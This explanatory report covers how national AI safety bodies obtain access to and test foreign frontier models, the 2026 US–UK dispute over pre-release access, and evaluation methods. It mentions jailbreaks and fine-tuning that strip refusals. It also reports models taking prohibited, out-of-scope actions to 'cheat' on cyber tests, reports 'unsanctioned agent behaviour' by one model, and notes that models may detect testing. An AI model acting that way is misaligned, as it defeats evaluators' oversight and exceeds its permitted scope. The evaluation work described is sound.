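# How national AI safety bodies oversee AI models built abroad

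## What national AI safety bodies are and why most of them oversee foreign models

A national AI safety body is a state organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Its staff may test whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They may also test whether a determined user can get past the developer's safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Governments usually call such a body an institute. Most institutes cannot compel a company to hand over a model or punish it for what the tests reveal. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions examined in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) had an evaluation body by July 2026, and none of the twenty hosted a developer of the most capable models.

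### Countries without a frontier developer

A frontier model is a general-purpose model, able to do many kinds of task, whose capability is at or near the highest available at the time. Any fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated as models improve. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Schwab and colleagues use that threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer, and they list the United States and China. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train and release general-purpose models, but published estimates put their training compute below the threshold. The UK does not count as a host either. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.

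A country in this position has to govern foreign models whose developers it "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. A licence would let the government set conditions before training begins. A tax on the developer's profits would give the country a share of the gains to offset the disruption. Without either, the government cannot intervene when a model acquires its capabilities. In one of their examples, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. The developer decides both in its home country, but the images can appear wherever people use the model.

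A country where people use or buy a foreign model (the host country) has limited power to oversee it. It can attach conditions to sales on its own territory, as the EU does. But it cannot halt a training run or inspect a laboratory abroad without the developer's consent or the help of the country where the developer is based (the home state).

Most host countries have therefore written rules for the parties they can reach, which are the firms that deploy models, the agencies that buy them, and the platforms that carry their output. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks such countries should focus on these rules because attempts to constrain frontier developers from abroad have little effect and may backfire. The mapping suggests that most of them already do this. But rules for deployers work best when the harm would come through a supervised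 firm, such as a bank that relies on a chatbot. They do much less about a user who gets help with a pathogen or a cyberattack directly from the model, and governments set up institutes largely to address risks of this second kind.

### The main bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) attributes the new name to a focus on serious risks with security implications. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that the government added a criminal misuse team at the same time. The institute has no statutory mandate. It tests the frontier models that companies choose to submit and publishes findings, but it cannot require anyone to change a model. In mid-2026 it reported having more than 100 technical staff, and its interim director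 was a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In 2026 the government abolished the institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and divided the ministry's responsibilities among two other departments and the Cabinet Office.

The American counterpart sits within NIST, the federal standards agency in the Commerce Department. Originally the US AI Safety Institute, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a reform that NIST (2025) announced to its staff and advisers in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The acronym CAISI still appears on the center's published assessments.

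CAISI works with American developers through voluntary agreements, but it also oversees foreign models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its remit, which includes evaluating the systems of "adversary" countries and looking for backdoors or other covert behaviour in them. According to NIST, the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's position towards Chinese developers is roughly that of the British or Japanese institute towards American ones. Its remit also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A foreign institute that wants help understanding an American model may therefore have to ask an agency instructed to resist any regulation by that institute's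 government that it considers burdensome and unnecessary.

CAISI is also small. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of November 2026, gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would be about $80 million. The centre had no permanent director at that point. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, describes a plan to move three of its senior officials into the White House, and two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had begun reporting there informally. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Some publication has since resumed. On 24 November, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment, a draft on how to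 measure the help a model adds to what a person could already do. It is still unclear whether reports on particular models will follow.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It can demand information from a developer, run its own evaluations, and require the developer to change a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers that do not comply can be fined.

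None of the remaining institutes in the mapping has enforcement powers, though the states around them use testing in different ways:

| Country | The institute and the arrangements around it |
|---|---|
| Japan | The government evaluates models with the developers' agreement and sets test requirements for the generative AI that it buys. It has no binding AI law that reaches general-purpose models. |
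| South Korea | The institute has no powers of its own. Duties on developers come from a statute, the Framework Act of 2025. |
| Singapore | The government publishes test methods, among them the AI Verify framework, and leaves firms to apply them. It has undertaken to test frontier models itself. |
| Canada | The former safety institute is now the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. The 2026 national strategy promises to expand it. |
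| India | The institute is advisory. Government guidelines recommend tests without requiring them. |
| Australia | The institute is advisory. The rules with most force concern what government agencies may adopt, above all in New South Wales. |

The mapping covers neither China nor the United States. China's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in 2025 as a grouping of existing research institutions and is not a regulator. Several governments belong to an international network through which their institutes run joint tests.

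Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's formal powers but not its resources for using them, so their mapping has no staff or budget figures like those for the British and American bodies. An institute in the table may be anything from a large laboratory to a small office.

### Closed and open-weight models

What an institute can do with a foreign model depends first on who holds the weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so outsiders can access the model only through the developer, whereas anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

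An institute has to ask the developer for access to a closed model. The developer decides which version the testers see, for how long, and whether they may test it without safeguards. Either the developer or its home state can end the arrangement, as happened in 2026 when UK AISI temporarily lost access to American models. But if testers find a dangerous weakness in a closed model, the developer can fix it, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model everywhere at once.

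Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI could therefore test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own, and a laboratory in Nairobi or Ottawa could have done the same. But the developer cannot recall the copies, so nobody can act on an institute's findings for every user. Users with modest skill can also remove the safeguards, so a good result on the original version is weak evidence about the versions in circulation.

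### Access, ability and power

Effective oversight of a foreign model needs access to it, the ability to test it, and the power to act on the results. Testing requires evaluators, secure computers and skill in elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Acting on the results means demanding a change, restricting the model or imposing a penalty. Different organisations often hold the access, the ability and the power.

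UK AISI can test models and has access to them by agreement, but it has no power over the companies that build them. It must persuade them to act, or persuade ministers and regulators who have powers of their own. The EU AI Office can order a developer to act, but Schwab and colleagues cite a critic who considers it under-resourced for its mandate, which may leave developers, rather than the Office, to lead in putting the EU's code of practice into effect. To fill some of the gap, the Office has contracted METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, to support its methods for assessing loss of control. The Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027.

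The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates has legal power but neither access to foreign models nor evaluators to test them. Its guidance on AI is formally soft law, yet a bank that ignores it risks its licence. This power covers only the bank and doesn't let the supervisor examine the foreign model that the bank's system runs on. Every country can access open-weight models for free, including countries with no evaluators to test them and no law to apply afterwards.

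A regulator that can keep a model out of its market can use that power to get access to the model. The ability to test the model is harder to obtain by law. A government that passes a strong law without hiring people who can test models will end up relying on what the developer tells it.

### What the twenty jurisdictions have enacted

The fullest evidence on how widely these three things diverge is the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, a working paper from August 2026 that is still open for comments. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, chosen for regional spread and for the languages the team could read: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts in each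 jurisdiction using the same search terms and sorted what they found by provision, which is roughly one section of a law or guideline. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for every jurisdiction. The final mapping contains 101 instruments with 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.

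Of these, 136 concern evaluation and verification, and only six of those are in binding law. Two of the six set up evaluation institutions without requiring anyone to undergo a test. One provides for the European Commission to assess certain systems built on general-purpose models before they reach the market, and another requires Brazilian courts to audit the impact assessments of their own AI. The other two, Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model.

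In the abstract, however, Schwab and colleagues write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. This contradicts their own count, and in the body of the paper they repeatedly describe the Korean statute as binding on developers. The abstract is probably wrong, and a reader who relies on it alone will miss one of the two laws that matter most. The paper is also inconsistent about Taiwan, which has evaluation rules according to the summary table but none according to the text.

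These errors do not change the broader result. Ninety of the 136 provisions list self-assessment, in which the organisation that built, bought or deployed a system checks it. Thirty allow an independent third party to do the checking, and some allow either. Most name a kind of test without defining a pass. Only two, one from the EU and one from the UK, call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. This is what a government worried about biological weapons most needs to know.

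The eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body are the EU, the UK, Canada, Germany, France, Switzerland, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Only the EU's body can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues attribute this to governments' mandates rather than a lack of technical skill, and they suggest that attaching consequences to existing evaluations may be the shortest route to binding oversight. That is plausible for a body such as UK AISI, but less so for institutes whose technical capacity nobody has measured, because a legal power to act on test results is of little use if the tests are poor.

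Two features of the method limit what can be concluded from the counts. The researchers left out instruments on defence and national security, which governments often do not publish, so the counts omit any powers that states hold over AI companies under security law. They also classified texts by legal form, which can misrepresent their practical force. Japan has no binding provisions in the dataset, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that firms there take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

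## Getting access to a closed model from a foreign developer

An institute that cannot compel a foreign developer to share its closed models has to ask for access, and the developer may refuse. UK AISI has relied on voluntary access since 2023. Even when a developer is willing, its government can block access. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models.

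### How a voluntary agreement works

The institute makes its agreement directly with the company. The American institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, before it became CAISI, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI has similar arrangements with the major developers and receives their models before deployment. UK AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. A promise to do joint research is weaker than a promise to deliver each new model, so anyone judging an institute's position should check which of the two it has.

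What the developer shares can vary widely. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, points out that developers settle access case by case and that evaluators and developers have no shared understanding of what "adequate" access means. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent months negotiating the type and scope of its access to one Anthropic model. An institute can shorten such negotiations by settling the details before there is a model to negotiate over. These details include the exact version, the state of the safeguards, the number of test days, which staff may use the model, and a duty on the developer to report any change it makes after the tests.

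The delivery date needs the same care. If testers find a flaw a month before launch, the developer can retrain the model or strengthen a filter, but if they find it two days before, the developer will probably launch anyway and promise a fix.

The UK government is strict about confidentiality. In January 2026, a parliamentary question asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the responsible minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers have an interest in keeping unreleased products secret, but the policy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the institute tested a model without announcing it or never received it.

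UK AISI can publish findings that embarrass a developer, but it must then ask the same developer for its next model. In August 2026 it described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A few weeks later, Anthropic did not supply the institute with Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that the company was retaliating, and the institute's director later wrote that nobody outside the United States had received the model. Still, any institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to soften its reports, so its managers should decide in advance who has the final say on publication.

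A developer that declines to give access faces no legal consequences. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to give the new British institute access to their models before release. Some did not, and a committee of MPs asked the next government to name them, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Narayan's answer in January 2026 suggests that the government has not made a practice of naming such developers.

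### What an institute offers in return

When a developer shares an unreleased model, its engineers have to support the testers, the launch may be delayed, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. The institute therefore needs to offer the developer some benefit in return.

The most immediate benefit to a developer is finding flaws before release, when it can still fix them in private. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests. But developers can get such testing elsewhere. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations but not to UK AISI, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. UK AISI's advantage is its size. Miles Brundage,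 a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said at the time that it has more overall capacity than CAISI. This gives it some bargaining power as long as its testers are better or more numerous than those available elsewhere.

Classified knowledge about threats is harder for a developer to buy. A developer can measure whether its model explains a step in making a pathogen, but it may not know which step real groups have failed at, while intelligence agencies sometimes do. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that UK AISI works with the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament. But an American developer can turn to its own government's agencies, so British intelligence is useful to it but seldom necessary. An institute in a country with small intelligence services has less to offer, except perhaps on threats to its own networks or in its own languages.

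Public credibility gives an institute limited power over developers. A developer whose agents have recently broken into other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026, benefits if it can cite an independent government test and risks bad publicity if it skips one. Anthropic received such publicity in September, but only after it had released the model. The government's secrecy weakens this power further. When ministers will not say which models the institute has tested, a developer gets little public credit for cooperating and little blame for refusing.

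A safety body's access to its own government is probably what a foreign developer values most, at least in a large country. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, two ministers wrote to British business leaders about the threat from such models (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). In November the institute briefed the prime minister by letter on the risk that AI capabilities could outpace human control, and he telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). A developer wants such briefings to rest on accurate tests of its model. It may also hope to sell to the government and to persuade ministers that they do not need a statute. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a commercial relationship of this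 kind with the UK. In October they offered a new British biosecurity lab model credits worth up to twice its public funding (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). A government with a small market and no prospect of passing a law has much less to offer a developer.

TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Commons committee in October that their companies would stop or withdraw a model if UK AISI or the intelligence agencies produced convincing evidence of danger. Both added that they do not control every copy that other firms host. The commitment is of little use unless an institute has access to the model, because it could hardly produce the evidence otherwise.

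### The dispute of 2026

Some steps in the British case rest on official statements and others on what unnamed people told reporters.

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. UK AISI published an evaluation that month, which found that the model was the first to complete the institute's simulated network attack. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview in June with Mythos 5 and with Fable 5, a version for general use with stronger safeguards. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to "both Mythos and Fable" before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

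The American position was already changing. In an executive order published on 2 June, the White House asked developers to voluntarily let the US government examine the most capable models before release. RUSI notes, however, that the order gives the government access before any other partner and that the threshold for which models it covers is classified.

Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to RUSI. A letter that five senators sent to the administration on 3 August, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), describes what followed. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department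 allowed a defined set of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. The trusted partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* records Anthropic's objection that the finding was narrow and that models already on the market carried the same risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that a warning from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the directive.

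Even after the directive was lifted, foreign institutions' access to Mythos "remained in limbo", according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for the lists of partners receiving their restricted cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

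Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times soon reported that UK AISI had not received it for testing, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the lack of access in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. Citing Anthropic, he wrote that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him describing the institute's access as covering "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This careful wording leaves room for important models that the institute does not see.

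The committee also had difficulty getting information. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date during the parliamentary recess.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The official called the request "our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company replied when ITPro asked for confirmation.

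Mint treats the missing Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying with this request. That may be right, since the official described an existing policy. But Anthropic released the model three weeks before the report appeared and has not publicly explained its decision. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, which is also consistent with the policy if American testers finished early enough to leave the British time for their own tests.

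The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Narayan made the official announcement the next day in a speech at Imperial College London. He said that the government had been working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that UK AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the speech at length. The word "retain" was consistent with the government's position, because ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any model other than the one Anthropic model.

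Narayan's speech confirms that UK AISI was testing a new American model, but it does not establish whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The only model he named comes from Google, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The period of doubt lasted nearly six weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's speech.

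Asked by Bloomberg whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", in an interview carried by NDTV Profit. The government has since put more money into the institute, including £120 million announced on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 30 November the prime minister offered the institute's expertise to developers and other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). A country that accepts will gain skilled evaluators, but if it also relies on the British institute for access to closed American models, it will depend on the consent of two governments.

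### The home state's veto

The American government's directive of June 2026 was a legal order. Its September request, if the reports are accurate, was informal, and so was its approval of partner lists. All three methods work through the developer, the one party that the home state can punish. RUSI observes that a company already in dispute with Washington has little leverage to refuse a voluntary request. Anthropic was in that position, because the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. The June directive also showed every other developer that the government can turn an informal request into a legal order.

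A foreign institute has no part in this process. It may get no notice, and it cannot appeal. It may not learn whether the developer declined by choice or on its government's instructions. The difference matters because an institute can offer a reluctant developer better terms, but only the home state can lift its own restriction. American legislators also lacked information. The five senators asked the administration which legal authority it would rely on, who makes the decisions, and how it would avoid disrupting access for allied users.

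The security case for testing in America first is that a model able to find unknown flaws in widely used software endangers anyone who has not yet repaired them. According to Mint, the senior official said the White House wanted time to secure US systems before American partners received the models. Each additional organisation with access also raises the risk of theft. A government responsible for its own networks can reasonably want to see such a model before foreigners do.

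The British reply, which a government spokesperson repeated in September, is that the risks "do not stop at national borders". British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and an attacker can strike the country that patches last. Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis, without making the United States any readier for one. Brundage's point about capacity also applies, because if UK AISI has more people able to test these models than CAISI does, excluding it means testers will find fewer flaws before release.

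These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The American argument supports a head start of days or weeks for models with serious cyber capabilities. It does not justify keeping a close ally out until after launch, and it is weak as a policy for every frontier model regardless of capability. In practice, the effect on UK AISI depends on how long the American review lasts. UK AISI can still run a useful test if the review ends well before release, but it cannot test before release at all if the review runs until launch day.

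There may be a further motive. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. To a government with that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. CAISI has been instructed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, which is consistent with his reading. If he is right, the British institute will need more than better security to keep its access.

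### Signs that access is failing

Access can get worse for months before a developer refuses it outright. An institute should keep its own record of the access it receives for each major release, because a run of late deliveries is much stronger evidence of a problem than a single one.

| Sign | What to record | Comparison from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Later delivery | Days between receiving the model and its public release | The reported White House request would delay delivery by the length of the American review. |
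| A weaker version | The exact version, the state of its safeguards, and whether testers elsewhere have a newer one | ENISA began testing Mythos 5 nine days after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. |
| Fewer test days | Days and queries allowed, compared with the same developer's previous model | The institute and the developer are likely to be the only ones with these figures. |
| One developer missing | Which developers delivered each major release | UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra but did not receive Mythos 5.1. |

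Each of these could have an innocent explanation. For example, a developer may finish a model late and have only a few days to give anyone. In September, The Next Web suggested watching whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached UK AISI before release. If it did, the Mythos 5.1 episode would look like an exception. If it did not, and OpenAI followed, the institute would be losing the access its work depends on. By the end of the month, press reports pointed to the second outcome, but they relied only on anonymous sources.

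Parliament and the public could judge this better if the institute published a yearly count of each developer's major releases and how many of them the institute had tested before launch. The count would reveal nothing about unreleased products, and it would restore some of the reputational pressure that secrecy now removes.

### Comparing the remedies

Only an agreement between governments deals with the veto directly, because only the home state can promise not to use it. The UK and the United States already had one, announced by UK AISI in April 2024, in which their institutes agreed to test models jointly and share model access. It did not prevent the events of 2026. One likely reason is that an agreement between two testing bodies could not bind the Commerce Secretary, who issued the directive, or the White House, which reportedly made the September request.

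A stronger agreement would therefore need the signature of the officials who can impose restrictions. It should set a maximum length for the American head start and require notice before any suspension. It should also exempt the institute's named staff from restrictions on foreign nationals, since a directive worded like June's would otherwise cover them even if they worked in the developer's own offices. A future administration could still abandon the agreement, but breaking a specific promise to an ally would have more serious consequences than quietly telephoning a company.

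In June, G7 governments discussed a wider version that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced capabilities. Chatham House warns that this would increase fears of a gap between the countries inside the scheme and those outside. Most of the institutes in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping would first be concerned about whether they qualified. RUSI prefers an industry-wide standard on who gets access, when and how. It argues that developers could more easily resist political pressure if they could point to a common rule. That seems right for informal requests, but a developer could not use such a standard to defy a legal order.

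Having several suppliers protects an institute if one company refuses access. In early September, UK AISI could still study the newest capabilities through GPT-6 Astra while Mythos 5.1 was unavailable to it. Having several suppliers offers little protection against the US government, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American and a single government request can cover all three. Open-weight models from China are outside Washington's control, but they lag behind the best closed models. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that could study only open-weight models would therefore learn about a new danger months after it first appeared in a closed model.

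Shared testing is the cheapest option for a small institute. In May 2026, UK AISI agreed to exchange findings and evaluation methods with its Australian counterpart. The European Commission also describes joint exercises run by the international network, the third of them on AI agents. These arrangements spread skill and save each country from building every test itself. They do not provide access to the model, because an institute that has borrowed one under a confidential agreement cannot pass it on. It might be able to share its results if the developer and the home state consent, but an institute that receives only results has to trust tests it could not repeat.

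An institute that cannot get access before release may be able to test the model afterwards. If the model is on general sale, the institute can open an account on launch day and start work, but the safeguards will be in place and users will already be exposed. This is not possible with a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the Mythos 5.1 episode by calling for compulsory testing. A host country's law could overcome a developer's reluctance, but if the home state forbade the transfer, the developer would have to disobey one of the two governments.

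A country with little money should first seek a written commitment from the developer's home state, even a modest one, and join shared tests in the meantime. Agreements with individual developers are still worth having because they settle practical terms that a treaty would leave out, but an institute should plan its work assuming that any of them may lapse without warning.

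## Testing a closed model with the developer's cooperation

A cooperating developer may give the evaluator anything from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the model's weights. Deeper access lets the evaluator draw stronger conclusions, but it makes a leak or theft more damaging.

### Levels of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI research paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), sets out this trade-off as a matrix. It compares six types of access, from sending prompts to entering the computers that run the model, with seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation, bypass of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the test. The paper also sorts access into three levels. Black-box access shows only the model's outputs, grey-box access adds part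 of its inner workings, and white-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

The paper draws on 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. It covers private evaluators but not government regulators. The same risks apply to a state institute, though one with security-cleared staff and classified computers can probably reduce some of them more than a small company can.

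An evaluator with an account on the public interface can send prompts and read the answers. This shows what an ordinary user gets and whether the safeguards resist the attacks the evaluator thought of. It does not show how capable the model is, because a model that refuses to plan an intrusion might be an expert or a novice at it. Failing to get past the safeguards is also weak evidence that they work. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and testers who wrote every prompt by hand might never have found them. This access adds little security risk if the model is already on sale, but if the model is unreleased, a stolen password gives an outsider early use of it.

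An evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards to measure what a user could get if every protection failed. It also needs the protected version to judge how hard those capabilities are to reach. Filters and monitors run alongside the model, so the developer can disable them for a single account. Refusal training is part of the weights, so the developer has to train a separate version to avoid it, and that version may differ from the public one in other ways. If someone steals the evaluator's login, the risk is much greater than with a public account, because the thief gets a model that will help with an attack. A version without safeguards does not by itself give the evaluator access to anything beyond the model's outputs.

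Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers may see only a summary. The full text, which Hurel and colleagues class as grey-box access, helps an evaluator work out why a run failed, such as whether the model lacked the skill or was one step from success when a tool broke. It may also show that the model suspected it was being tested. But the text is not a complete record of how the model produced its answer, so innocent reasoning does not prove that the model behaved well. Leaked reasoning could help a competitor train an imitation, and it may contain dangerous detail that the final answer leaves out.

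Fine-tuning means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. If a little fine-tuning brings out an ability that prompting did not, the model probably had it already. If the model still fails after serious training, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. But it is hard to tell whether the training uncovered an ability or taught it. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, so the institute may create a more dangerous model than the one it received, which someone must then delete.

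From internal documents and conversations with staff, an evaluator can learn things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the training data included the test questions, which threats the developer considered, and whether the developer's own tests gave different results. This information is limited to what the developer believes and has chosen to share, so it cannot replace independent tests. A leak would expose trade secrets and known weaknesses, but it would not by itself give anyone the model.

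An evaluator with the weights can examine and alter the model's internal activity as it runs, and repeat a test without asking permission. Hurel and colleagues think this white-box access probably gives the most accurate risk assessments, but no method of inspecting weights can yet prove that a dangerous ability is absent. Theft is the main risk, because the developer cannot recall stolen weights. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the developer's own computers, though this makes them somewhat less independent.

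The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to giving external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but Hurel and colleagues note that the code does not define appropriate access. An institute negotiating its first agreement would probably do best to ask for a version of the model without safeguards, the model's full reasoning, and a named engineer who will answer questions. This is enough for most capability tests and lets the developer keep the weights.

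### From a threat to a score

An evaluation starts by specifying the threat, including who would do what and how much the model would help. A testable question might be whether the model, starting inside a company's network and working alone, can take over the most protected part of that network. "Can it hack?" is too vague to test. The threat also determines the kind of test. If the threat involves a novice getting advice from the model, the institute needs a human uplift trial, which compares people working with the model to people working without it.

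UK AISI uses two main kinds of cybersecurity task. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained puzzle in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker has to link many steps across several machines. Puzzles are easy to run in large numbers, but they test skills in isolation. A range is closer to a real attack, but it takes far longer to build and run.

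A model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. UK AISI groups its puzzles by the skill they demand, from non-expert to expert. It also estimates the longest tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. On that measure, frontier models' cyber ability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to a February 2026 estimate quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The baseline matters for policy because a model that matches a novice adds little to the threat from professional criminals, while one that matches an expert could give many more people an expert's abilities.

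Elicitation then determines how much of the model's ability the test brings out. The evaluator gives the model instructions, tools, and a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and keep working for hours. It also sets a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A poor scaffold or a small budget can make a dangerous model look harmless. UK AISI has found that raising the budget changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. The evaluator can check its elicitation by asking the developer for its own best score on similar tasks. If the evaluator's score is much lower, its elicitation is probably at fault.

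A model can reach a test's goal, such as finding a password or a hidden file, by a route the test was meant to exclude. UK AISI calls it cheating when a model takes a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete the task. Every model it tested tried this at least sometimes on its cyber evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A success obtained by cheating may overstate the skill being tested and reveal a different problem. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of each run as well as count the successes. The records are long, and UK AISI has released a tool called Transect to help evaluators follow them.

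### What a few runs can establish

A model's output is partly random, so the model may solve a task on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators have to use the few runs they can do to estimate its true success rate, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the model attempted the task a very large number of times.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The standard exact method rules out any rate so low that a result at least as high as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time. It rules out high rates in the same way. When a model fails all ten runs, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which ten straight failures have a 2.5% chance:

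(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.025<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.31

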